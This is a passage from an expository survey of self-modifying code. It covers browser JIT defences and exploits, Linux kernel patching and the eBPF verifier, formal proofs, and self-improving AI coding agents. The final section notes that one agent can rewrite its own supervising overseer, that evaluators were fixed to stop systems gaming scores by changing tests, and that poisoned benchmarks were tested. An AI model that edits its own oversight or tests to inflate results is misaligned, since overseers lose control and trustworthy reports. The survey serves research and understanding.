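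Apple also requires this protection. Its chips do not allow a memory page to be writable and executable at once, which caused the crashes that interrupted Mozilla's 2023 change. Firefox therefore had to keep the protection on those chips.

Some Intel processors have a related feature called memory protection keys. The operating system labels each page with a key, and a thread can change its own permissions for all pages with that key by writing to a register. Lehmann (2021), in *[wasm] Write-protection of generated code with PKEYs/PKU*, began testing the keys in V8 because changing page permissions through the operating system was slow and affected all threads. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes using the keys outside browsers, on servers that run customers' JavaScript with V8.

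Attackers can get around per-thread permissions by changing the instructions before they reach the code cache. *Control-flow Integrity in V8* explains that the compiler first assembles its instructions in ordinary writable memory. If an attacker alters them there, the compiler, which has permission to write to the code cache, copies the altered version into it. Protecting the ordinary memory as well doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can then alter the pointer the compiler uses to find that memory.

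They therefore decided to treat the compiler's output as untrusted and check it. Before the engine copies instructions into executable memory, a verifier confirms that they do not call the operating system directly, jump to unapproved places or change the thread's own permissions. Early tests found no slowdown on two standard benchmarks. Generated code can still damage ordinary data, but the attacker in this scenario can already do that. Esage's 2026 survey lists the per-thread protection on Apple chips as active by default in Chrome, with known bypasses.

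### A separate compiler process

Song and colleagues proposed moving the compiler out of the process that runs the web page. The two processes share the memory that holds generated code, but only the compiler's process can write to it and only the page's process runs it. An attacker therefore can't use a thread in the page's process to overwrite the code, because that process never has write permission, even briefly. They built this for V8 with about 3,000 lines of new code. It slowed V8's own benchmarks by 6.9% on 32-bit machines and 5.65% on 64-bit ones.

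Their security argument rests on the assumption that the compiler itself has no exploitable flaws. Microsoft tested that assumption when it adopted the same basic arrangement for Edge in 2017 to make the compiler compatible with Arbitrary Code Guard. According to Microsoft, a separate process compiles the JavaScript and places the finished code in the memory of the process that requested it.

Fratric (2018), in *Bypassing Mitigations by Attacking JIT Server in Microsoft Edge*, examined the compiler process for Google and found multiple flaws. The arrangement is delicate because the compiler process has a power that the page's process lacks and must use it at the request of that process, which an attacker may already control. Google made one flaw public in February 2018 because Microsoft had not fixed it in time, and The Register reported that Fratric doubted whether the eventual fix was adequate.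 Microsoft had fixed the flaws by the time he published his analysis, but he expected similar problems in any browser that separated its compiler in this way.

Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on the same code base as Chrome, including V8. Norman wrote in 2021 that Edge could not use Arbitrary Code Guard in the processes that display web pages, because V8 needed memory pages that were writable and executable at once. Microsoft had designed the guard for Edge, but Edge now had to run without it wherever the JIT compiler was on.

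### Constants that become instructions

The controls described so far restrict who may write to generated code, but they don't stop JIT spraying, an attack in which the compiler itself writes the attacker's instructions. If a script contains the number 1234, the compiler may copy it unchanged into a machine instruction. As in Shacham's attack, an x86 processor can start in the middle of that instruction and read a different one. An attacker can therefore choose numbers whose bytes are also useful instructions, then use a separate bug to make the program jump to those bytes. Making the compiler produce many copies improves the odds that a guessed address will hit one.

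Write-xor-execute doesn't prevent this, because the compiler had permission to write the page. A check on who requested the code wouldn't prevent it either, because browsers routinely run scripts from strangers.

The main defence is constant blinding, which hides each constant with a random number. Suppose the compiler picks 5071. It writes two instructions in place of one:

1. LOAD 6305, which is 1234 plus 5071.
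2. SUBTRACT 5071.

The result is still 1234, but the attacker cannot predict either of the numbers now in memory. Real compilers generally combine the numbers with an exclusive-or instead of adding them. Compilers may also split constants into parts, or insert do-nothing instructions at random places to make positions in the code harder to predict.

Blinding makes the code longer and slower, so engines did not apply it to every constant. Athanasakis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2015) found that it covered only constants of three bytes or more, and built working attacks from shorter ones. They estimated that blinding every constant would add up to 80% more instructions. *SoK* (Gawlik and Holz, 2018) surveys the many attacks and countermeasures that followed the first JIT spraying attack. Blinding makes JIT spraying harder but does not prevent errors in the compiler's analysis of the code,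 which let an attacker corrupt memory without hiding instructions in constants.

### Sandboxes for hostile code

A sandbox limits what generated code can reach, even if the code is malicious. One method, software-based fault isolation, adds instructions that keep every memory access within a permitted region. On the decimal machine, a program might be allowed addresses 5000 to 5999. Before each write, an added instruction replaces the first digit of the address with 5, so a write to 8123 changes location 5123 instead. The program can damage its own data but not other programs' data. A similar step limits its jumps, and a verifier blocks any code that lacks these instructions from running.

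*Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues, 2011) extended this method to programs that change their instructions as they run. It built on Native Client, a Google system that checked fixed programs before running them. In the extended version, a sandboxed program cannot write to its own code. It submits new instructions to trusted software outside the sandbox, which verifies them before installing them. The trusted software also checks later patches. The instructions in a patch must start at the same addresses as the ones they replace, so that a thread already running the code cannot land in the middle of an instruction.

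They ran V8 and Mono, a runtime for Microsoft's .NET languages, inside the sandbox. The slowdown varied with the benchmark, language and processor, but was generally moderate and close to zero in some important cases. The advantage of their approach is that a flaw in the compiler cannot produce code that escapes the sandbox, provided the verifier and the software around it are correct.

Sandboxing a browser's whole engine this way is harder than sandboxing an engine that runs by itself, because the rest of the browser constantly exchanges data with it. Sharma and colleagues did it for Firefox in 2026. Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey, offers 2,250 functions to other parts of the browser, and the team had to make those connections safe before separating the engine. They also changed its JIT compilers to add the protective instructions and wrote a verifier to check the compilers' output. The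 verifier caught missing protections that the team would otherwise have overlooked.

They restricted only writes and jumps, and let the engine read any memory in its process. Firefox already gives different websites separate processes, so a compromised engine should not be able to read another site's secrets. Even with reads unrestricted, the sandboxed browser was 24.82% slower on JetStream, which tests JavaScript, and 24.43% slower on Speedometer, which tests the browser as a whole. Mozilla engineers contributed to the work, but a slowdown of about 25% will be hard to accept in Firefox, which dropped write protection because of much smaller slowdowns.

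Google chose a design for Chrome that has much less overhead, called the V8 sandbox. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a process that handles web pages, and that 60% of them used a flaw in V8. Nearly all such flaws first corrupt memory in V8's heap, where it stores the objects that scripts create. The sandbox is designed to keep the damage from spreading beyond that heap, on the assumption that an attacker can already read and write everything in it.

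It does this mainly by removing full addresses from the heap. On the decimal machine, an object might contain the address 5123, which an attacker could change to 8123 to reach the rest of the browser. The sandboxed version stores only 123 and adds 5000 when it uses the number. Whatever three digits the attacker writes, the result is between 5000 and 5999. V8 does the same with 40 binary digits and a region of one terabyte. For data outside the region, the heap contains only the number of an entry in a table that the attacker should not be able to change. This slows typical work by about 1% or less.

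Mistakes in code outside the sandbox can still let an attacker corrupt memory there. Suppose that code reserves space using one count of an object's properties stored in the heap, but fills the space using another. An attacker who changes the second count can make the code write past the end of the space. V8's developers found that nearly all the escapes they had seen so far were simple memory errors like this, which ordinary defences can prevent, unlike the subtle flaws in the compiler. In 2024, with Chrome 123, they began paying outside researchers who found escapes, and described the sandbox as a sort of beta release.

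By June 2026 the V8 sandbox was on by default in 64-bit Chrome on nearly all systems, but Esage listed it as having known bypasses. A version that uses protection keys to enforce the boundary in hardware was still experimental. Sharma and colleagues call the sandbox unsound and say that attackers have frequently bypassed it. Still, an attacker now needs a second flaw to get from V8's heap to the rest of the process, and the sandbox causes only about a twentieth of the slowdown that full isolation caused in Firefox.

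### Switching the compiler off

A browser can avoid these exceptions by running all JavaScript in an interpreter. Norman's team at Microsoft argued for this in 2021. About 45% of the publicly catalogued V8 vulnerabilities since 2019 concerned the JIT compiler, and a Mozilla analysis found that more than half of the Chrome exploits seen in real attacks used a JIT flaw. With the compiler off, Edge could also apply Arbitrary Code Guard to its page processes again, which would make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

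The effect of turning off the compiler depends on what the user does. Scores on JavaScript benchmarks fell by as much as 58%. But in Microsoft's broader tests, which imitate real websites, most results did not change. Among the page-loading tests that got worse, the average loss was about 17%. Power use fell in some tests and rose in others, and start-up times only improved. Norman said that people with the compiler off rarely noticed a difference in daily browsing, though he called this evidence anecdotal. V8's developers expected programs to become 1.5 to 10 times slower or worse, but they were considering heavy computation and a more drastic change that would also rewrite the rest of the engine in a safe language.

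The option reached ordinary Edge users in November 2021, according to The Record's *Microsoft silently enables ‘Super Duper Secure Mode’ for Edge*. It is now called enhanced security mode and is off by default. The setting Microsoft recommends disables the JIT compiler on unfamiliar sites but keeps it on for sites the user visits often. A strict setting disables it everywhere, but Microsoft considers that unsuitable for most people. Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022 for people who may face targeted spyware, disables the compiler in Safari. Android's Advanced Protection Mode also turns off JavaScript optimisation.

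Sharma and colleagues report that 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025 would have worked without the JIT compiler. The other seven (58%) depended on it, which fits the earlier finding that more than half of real exploits did. They also cite a study that found 23 flaws in the interpreter that Edge uses in its enhanced mode, any of which could let an attacker run code. An interpreter needs no writable code pages, but it still processes input from hostile websites.

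## Operating systems that patch themselves under supervision

The Linux kernel, which Android phones and most servers use, changes its own instructions while it runs to save time, trace faults and close security holes without a restart. Its developers have the whole program in advance, unlike browser developers, whose software changes its code because it cannot know what program a website will send. Kernel developers accept these changes under strict conditions. The kernel keeps a list of the places that may change, a few shared routines do the writing, and a fixed procedure keeps other processor cores from running a half-written instruction.

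### Switchable branches

The kernel contains many features that are nearly always off, such as debugging checks. An ordinary program would load a flag from memory, test it, and jump to the feature's code if the flag was set. In code that runs millions of times a second, the test wastes time. Instead, the kernel has a single do-nothing instruction where the test would go, and overwrites it with a jump when someone turns the feature on, as Baron's *Static Keys* describes. John Mashey had stored flags in jump instructions in much the same way on the System/360.

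In the kernel's version, the compiler also records every such site in a table, with the instruction's address, the jump's destination and the switch that controls it. To flip a switch, the kernel looks up that switch's sites and rewrites only those. Each site can hold one of two instructions, so a reader can list every form the program can take. Each processor family needs its own patching routine, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys* states that a kernel without one falls back to the usual load, test and jump. According to comments in the kernel source file *jump label*, frequent rewriting slows the machine significantly.

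Function tracing applies the same method on a larger scale. The compiler puts a call to the tracer at the start of nearly every kernel function, and the kernel replaces these tens of thousands of calls with instructions that do nothing. To see when a function runs, an administrator can have the kernel restore that function's call and later remove it.

### Changing an instruction that other cores may be running

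The kernel's code is on pages that are executable but not writable. To change an instruction on an x86 processor, the patching routine gives the page a second, writable address, much like the double mapping in some browsers. But this address exists only during the write, and only the core doing the writing can use it. A lock allows only one patch at a time.

The other cores may reach the instruction at any moment. On x86 a jump usually takes five bytes, so a core that arrived halfway through the change could run a mixture of old and new bytes. Linux avoids this as follows:

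1. It replaces the first byte with a breakpoint, a one-byte instruction that sends any core reaching it to a special routine. That routine does what the new instruction would have done and lets the core continue.
2. It makes every core discard instructions that it has already fetched.
3. It writes the other four bytes, which no core can reach because of the breakpoint, and makes the cores discard what they have fetched again.
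4. It replaces the breakpoint with the first byte of the new instruction and repeats the discarding.

A core therefore runs either the old instruction or the new one, never a mixture. *Runtime Code Modification Explained, Part 1* (2015) notes that self-modifying code had become harder to write since the 486, because Intel had weakened some of its processors' guarantees to allow more internal optimisation.

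### The damaged network cards of 2008

An early version of function tracing permanently damaged hardware. In 2008, testers of pre-release versions of Linux 2.6.27 reported that their Intel network adapters had stopped working. The Launchpad bug report *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk* traced the fault to corruption of the adapter's permanent memory, which held data such as its network address. A firmware update might fix this, but some owners might have to replace the part. All the reports involved a new driver called e1000e, so it was the natural suspect.

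The tracer at that time built its list of sites while the kernel was running. When a function first called the tracer, the tracer recorded the address of the call, and a background task later replaced the call with a do-nothing instruction. Brandeburg (2008), an Intel engineer, reconstructed how this went wrong:

1. A kernel module, a piece of the kernel that loads separately, ran its start-up code. The code called the tracer, which recorded the address.
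2. The module no longer needed its start-up code, so the kernel freed the memory.
3. The e1000e driver loaded and asked for a range of addresses through which to control the network adapter. It got the same addresses, which now led to the adapter's permanent memory and its controls.
4. The tracer's background task went to the recorded address to replace a call that was no longer there.

As a safeguard, the tracer used an instruction that compares memory with an expected value and writes only if they match. In ordinary memory, the comparison would have failed and nothing would have changed. But the instruction's behaviour is undefined for device addresses, and Linux Pro Magazine's *Security Lessons Ftrace* explains that in this case it wrote even without a match.

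Brandeburg concluded that the driver was never at fault. Rostedt (2008), who wrote the tracer, accepted that his code should have been more careful, but insisted that there were two bugs. He argued that no driver should leave a card in a state where one stray write can destroy it. He was "actually glad that ftrace was the culprit", because it made the fault reproducible. He seems right, since any other stray write in the kernel could have done the same damage, perhaps on one machine in a thousand, and nobody would have found the cause.

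The developers fixed both. Jaeger (2008) reported in *Intel e1000e Corruption Fixed* that openSUSE's second beta already protected the adapter's memory, and Intel changed the driver to block writes to that memory from start-up onward. According to Launchpad, Rostedt marked the tracing feature as broken in the stable kernel on 15 October so that people could not easily switch it on. Linux 2.6.28 fixed the tracer itself. The build tools now list the call sites before the kernel runs, and the kernel removes a module's start-up code from the list when it frees that code's memory. The tracer also reads and checks the existing instruction before writing.

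### Replacing a function without a restart

Live patching uses the tracer's call sites to replace whole functions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* explains that users want security fixes but are reluctant to restart a machine during a long scientific computation or when it is busiest. A live patch is a module containing corrected versions of some functions. The kernel activates the tracer's call at the start of each old function and uses it to redirect execution to the new one.

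Redirecting one function is fairly simple, but a patch that changes several can leave the kernel inconsistent. Suppose one function stores a length in inches and another reads it, and a patch changes both to centimetres. A task that stored 10 with the old function and read it with the new one would treat 10 inches as 10 centimetres, even though each function is correct on its own.

Linux therefore switches one task at a time, which the Linux kernel documentation describes as a hybrid of two earlier systems, kGraft and kpatch. For a sleeping task, the kernel reads the return addresses on its stack to find which functions it is partway through. If the patch changes none of them, the task can switch to the new versions of the patched functions. Otherwise the kernel leaves it on the old ones and tries again later. A task can also switch when it returns from the kernel to the user's program, because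 it is then not partway through any kernel function. Old and new versions run side by side until every task has switched.

One task that sleeps for a long time inside an old function can hold up the whole patch. The administrator can force the change, but then loses the protection against mixed versions. The stack check also does not test whether the corrected function is any good. That depends on the people who wrote and tested the patch, and machines that accept only signed modules at least check who they were.

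### Letting outsiders add programs to the kernel

Live patches come from people with authority over the kernel. eBPF, which runs small extra programs inside the kernel, is open to a wider group, including companies that filter network traffic or watch for attacks. Their programs arrive as bytecode, which a verifier examines. If a program passes, the kernel's JIT compiler usually turns it into machine instructions. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that a program accesses memory safely, follows a bounded path and finishes on every possible input.

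It does this without running the program, by following the possible paths through the instructions and tracking the range of values each register could hold. Suppose a program reads a number x from a network packet and uses it to pick an item from a list of 16, numbered 0 to 15.

| What the program does | What the verifier works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads item x, where x is any one-byte number | x is from 0 to 255 | refused |
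| Stops if x is above 15, then reads item x | x is from 0 to 15 | accepted |
| After the same check, sets y to 15 − x and reads item x + y | x + y is from 0 to 30 | refused |
| Repeats a loop 100 times | the loop ends | accepted |
| Repeats a loop until a packet contains a certain value | the loop may never end | refused |

The third program is safe, because x + y is always 15. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each register and does not record how x and y are related, so it adds the two upper limits and gets 30. It also rejects any program it hasn't finished checking after examining a million instructions, even if the program would have passed.

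*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that a refusal can be hard to understand because the error message marks where checking stopped, which may be far from the mistake. The paper's tool looks for where the program lost the property it needed. With that information, an AI model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on its first try, up from 22.

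### What the verifier has let through

If the verifier calculates a range wrongly, it may accept a program that reads or writes anywhere in the kernel. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2020, Manfred Paul exploited such a mistake to gain full control of an Ubuntu machine from an ordinary account. The verifier had derived too narrow a range from a comparison of 32-bit numbers. Partly because of such flaws, most Linux systems now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, although the verifier was originally attractive partly because it could check programs from untrusted users.

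Other programs cause harm even when the verifier works correctly. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. A tool that uses an AI model to translate eBPF programs into Rust found nine bugs in existing programs, eight of which their developers have confirmed and fixed. The worst bug leaked about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory with every file name the program reported, because the program copied a fixed amount of data however short the name was. The verifier could confirm that the copy fitted into its destination, but it could not determine where the name ended. The leaked data included kernel addresses that an attacker could use to bypass address randomisation.

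### Signing a program that changes as it loads

The verifier also doesn't check who wrote a program. A signature could show this, but an eBPF program changes between the developer's machine and the kernel. *BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the loading software fills in references to the program's data tables, which differ on every run, and adjusts the program to the layout of the running kernel. A signature on the original would not match the modified program, and nobody can sign the modified program in advance.

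Linux 6.18, released in late 2025, got around this with a loader, a small eBPF program that needs no adjustment, so the developer can sign it. The loader contains a hash of the real program and its data. The kernel checks the signature on the loader, then the loader checks the hash, makes the adjustments and loads the real program. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reports a long argument over that division of work. Linux's security modules, which enforce an administrator's policy, had to allow or refuse the load before the loader had checked anything. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive and argued that whoever trusts the signed archive can trust what it unpacks.

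Moore (2026), who maintains the security modules, objected in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* that administrators would then have to make sure every loader did its check properly, including loaders from companies that don't publish their source. He supported a rival called Hornet. The Linux kernel documentation's *Hornet* describes how it would have checked the signed program's data tables in the kernel as well. Singh (2026), in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, replied for the eBPF side that two signing schemes would burden everyone who ships such programs. Linus Torvalds refused Hornet in June 2026, writing that he was "not competent to make a judgment call" between the two designs and so went by the opinion of the people who maintain the code (Torvalds, 2026).

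Although Hornet's supporters lost the vote, their argument largely prevailed. In *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Borkmann (2026) called the existing chain of hashes sound but acknowledged that the kernel never checked the data itself, which had been the recurring complaint. His patches extend the signature to cover the loader and everything it will install, and the kernel checks all of it before the loader runs. Another eBPF maintainer accepted the sixth version of the patches into the development tree on 8 July 2026.

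Signing remains optional, so an unsigned program loads as before unless a security module forbids it. A signed program must still pass the verifier, because a signature does not show that a program is safe.

### Mitigations written by AI

The newest use of eBPF combines most of these controls. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco introduced Shirudo, open-source software that protects running Linux systems while their operators prepare a proper fix. AI agents write small eBPF programs called shields. According to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, a shield can block the path an attack needs, replace the vulnerable code or report an attempted attack. The operator signs each shield before machines install it.

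The case for it is speed. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in *shirudo*, note that Cloudflare restarts its servers on a four-week cycle, and that even an eBPF mitigation for one serious flaw took 26 to 30 hours to cover all of them. They had an AI model write programs to detect attacks on 489 serious vulnerabilities:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Loaded and worked in tests | 317 |
| Needed a kernel module that was missing | 89 |
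| Refused by the verifier | 34 |
| Needed a kernel function that was missing or merged into another | 22 |
| Not written, because the model lacked the source reference | 20 |
| Could not attach to the kernel | 7 |

Detecting an attack is much easier than stopping it without side effects. Of the 317, Fastabend and colleagues had turned only 30 into verified mitigations, and these often had to block more than the attack. For example, a shield may prevent programs from opening a whole type of network connection because the flaw is too deep in the kernel to reach. Fastabend and colleagues leave people to decide whether the protection is worth the lost function. The verifier can't help with this decision, since a shield that blocks all legitimate traffic can still be memory-safe. LeMagIT's *Shirudo* (2026) describes the shields as stopgaps not yet proven in real use.

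### Proofs about programs that change

Traditional methods for proving a program correct assume that its instructions don't change. *Certified self-modifying code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) drops that assumption. In its method, a statement about memory also specifies the instructions stored there, and the proof must show that the statement remains true as the program rewrites them.

The summing loop on the decimal machine shows what this involves. Its three numbers are in locations 100 to 102, and the central statement would be that at the start of each pass, for some k from 0 to 2, location 2 holds 1100 + k and location 50 holds the sum of the first k numbers. The proof then goes like this:

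1. At the start, k is 0. Location 2 holds 1100, which is ADD 100, and the total is 0.
2. If the statement is true for k, the pass adds the number in location 100 + k and writes 1101 + k into location 2. Both parts of the statement are then true for k + 1.
3. The loop repeats while location 2 holds less than 1103. When it stops, k has reached 3 and the total includes all three numbers.

The first step fails on a second run, so a programmer attempting a proof would have had to notice the fault that Wilkes and his colleagues fixed with two extra orders. The programmer also has to prove that nothing overwrites the other eight instructions. Shao and colleagues let each proof mention only the memory that its piece of code uses, so that a change elsewhere doesn't invalidate it.

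They checked their proofs by computer and covered many kinds of self-modifying code, including programs that generate code, encrypt themselves or copy themselves through memory. But the programs were tiny. One was a boot loader, which starts a computer and has to fit into 512 bytes on a PC.

A JIT compiler is a harder case because its output depends on its input. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* proves two versions correct, one that generates all its code at once and one that generates code as the program needs it. Myreen had to specify the input language, the x86 instructions and the instruction cache. If he had ignored the cache, he could have "proved" the correctness of a compiler that runs stale instructions. His input language had only a handful of instructions, so it was far simpler than JavaScript.

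The kernel's eBPF compilers are closer to a practical size for proofs, and their input language is simple enough to specify fully. In 2020 Luke Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington built a proof tool for these compilers called Jitterbug. They used it to write a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors, more than a thousand lines of C, and to prove that it translates each eBPF instruction correctly. They also found 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers that Linux already used. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) proved part of the verifier's arithmetic correct. This arithmetic tracks whether each binary digit of a number is known to be 0, known to be 1 or unknown. The paper's improved multiplication has been in Linux since version 6.18.

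Proofs can also let the verifier accept more safe programs. In an extension called BCF, the person submitting a program supplies a proof for a step that the verifier can't work out, such as x + y being 15 in the earlier example. The kernel then needs only a checker for such proofs, which is simpler than software that finds them. But when *Keel*'s developers tried to describe BCF's checker formally, they found 13 previously unknown bugs in it. An attacker could use some of them to forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted. *Keel* replaces it with a checker that they proved correct in the proof language Lean, and it accepts proofs in the same format. The correctness proof covers only the checker, so safety still depends on the rest of the verifier requesting a proof of the right condition.

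## How AI systems change their own scaffolding and weights

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for an AI agent because nobody can specify exactly how a model will respond to a change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of giving a software-writing agent a new testing tool, a seemingly useful change that may only confuse the model, depending on its training. Self-modifying agents therefore try a change and measure the result.

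### One turn of the loop

Most of these agents work on programming tasks, since an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own scaffold. A typical turn of the loop has six steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a method of scoring. The scaffold saves a transcript of what the model wrote and which tools it used.
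2. A model reads the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. It might notice that the agent can edit a file only by rewriting all of it, which is slow and sometimes damages other lines.
3. The model proposes a change, such as a tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone.
4. The agent writes the tool and adds it to a copy of its own scaffold.
5. The new version attempts the benchmark, and the evaluator scores it.
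6. A rule determines whether to keep the new version, and which version to change next.

Because the agent edits a copy, the new version starts as a separate program. This is closer to a compiler building the next version of itself than to EDSAC's summing loop. One exception is the Gödel Agent, which has tools for changing small parts of itself while it runs, according to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025).

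### Early versions

AI systems that change themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules in a form it could edit and test. But it depended on its user for steps 5 and 6, judging the results and removing unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), automated those steps on a small scale. The researchers started with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompted GPT-4 for several better versions and returned the one that scored best. They then ran the improver on its own code. GPT-4 suggested well-known search methods, such as keeping several candidates at once or combining parts of good ones, and the resulting improver did better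 on a few small tasks. The paper does not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself did not change.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns and colleagues built SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), which can edit its entire Python codebase, including its prompts, tools and overseer. The overseer is a second model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can stop it if it is stuck or has strayed from the task. The agent can therefore rewrite the component that supervises it, but the models' weights stay fixed.

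The best version so far makes each new change. To find the best version, SICA combines the benchmark score, from 0 to 1, with the cost and time per problem:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 scores 0.85: 0.5 for solving it, 0.2 for low cost and 0.15 for speed. An agent that solves it in 270 seconds for $8 scores 0.575. An agent that gave up immediately, at no cost, would score 0.5 without solving the problem. SICA's agents did not start giving up, and their accuracy rose, but the example shows that which behavior gets rewarded depends heavily on the scoring formula.

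The main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The agent receives the code of an open-source project and has to fix the bug so that the project's tests pass. SICA also attempted 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, which resemble those in programming competitions. These are the results for some of its 16 versions, with cost and time averaged over all the benchmarks in the run:

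| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 17% | 65% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 | 148 s |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 | 115 s |

The run cost about $7,000. The rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be luck, although 53% is the highest of 16 measurements. Many of the smaller changes could be luck, because chance can easily shift a score on 50 tasks by seven points. The LiveCodeBench gain, from 65% to 71%, is within that range.

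The early gains came largely from better tools for editing files and finding code. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, SICA barely improved. Its main agent often just passed the question to a model trained for reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

SICA also needs a capable model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which tests whether poisoned benchmarks can contaminate agents like SICA, found that the open model gpt-oss-120b was too weak to drive SICA's self-improvement. SICA's instructions tell the agent only to get better at writing code, without warning it about common mistakes.

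### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that always builds on its best version can get stuck, because some useful changes lower the score at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore archives every version that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and any archived version may become the parent of a new one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with an agent that ran on the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Testing every version of the agent on hundreds of tasks would have been expensive, so they first tested each on 10 SWE-bench tasks. Versions that could still edit code attempted 50 more, and the strongest attempted another 140.

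After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent could now view selected lines, replace single passages, make several attempts at a task, and have another model choose the best one. Its ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Two variants of the experiment, which both ended with lower scores than the full DGM, help explain the result. In one, the original agent made all the changes, rather than its improved versions, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, each new version replaced the last, with no archive, and one bad change made later progress harder.

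The improvements also worked in other settings, which suggests that the DGM did not simply learn the quirks of its benchmark:

| Test | Original agent | Best agent from the SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, exercises in several programming languages | 14.2% | 28.9% |

One run took about two weeks. The DGM could edit its agents' Python code but not the model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the step that proposed changes. In that step, a model received the agent's code, a transcript and the private tests that the agent had not seen, and had to describe one improvement that would help on any project.

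Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that newer models have come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, so the DGM's 50% is now mainly of historical interest. But the DGM showed that changing a model's scaffold could more than double its score without changing its weights.

### Hyperagents

The DGM's design assumes that doing the task well and improving the agent require the same skill. That is plausible for programming, but an agent that learns to write better poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is just to modify any part of the codebase.

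The model, the evaluator, the tasks and the number of iterations stay fixed, partly to stop the system from improving its score by changing the tests. In the main experiments, so does the rule for choosing parents, which gives each version a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Here m is the average score of the three best versions. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that have had few chances to produce children. With only three versions in the archive, the rule might work out like this:

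| Version | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.158 | 26% |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.291 | 48% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.159 | 26% |

Version A has the highest score, but the system has already tried it four times, so it is no more likely to be chosen than the much weaker C.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on two jobs outside ordinary programming. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that tell a simulated four-legged robot how well it is doing as it learns to move. These are the median test scores from five runs:

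| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM, unchanged | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each job | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The rise from 0% to 71% overstates the improvement, because the original agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half the decisions right. The hyperagents had no statistically significant lead over the DGM that people had customised for each job, but they matched it without that customisation.

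The meta agents added features that nobody had asked for, including a record of past scores and a file of notes. In one run, the notes record that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh. A later correction made the judging too lenient, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers with only 52% accuracy. According to the notes, phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt caused this, and the next version included explicit grounds for rejection.

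The best evidence that the system got better at making improvements comes from moving its agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent had 50 attempts to build a good grader, and its median result was 0%. Meta agents from the earlier runs reached about 62%, even when they started with the original task agent, so the skill that carried over was mostly the meta agent's. But when the full system ran for 200 iterations, it reached 61% from scratch and 64% with the experienced agents, a difference that could be chance. The experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

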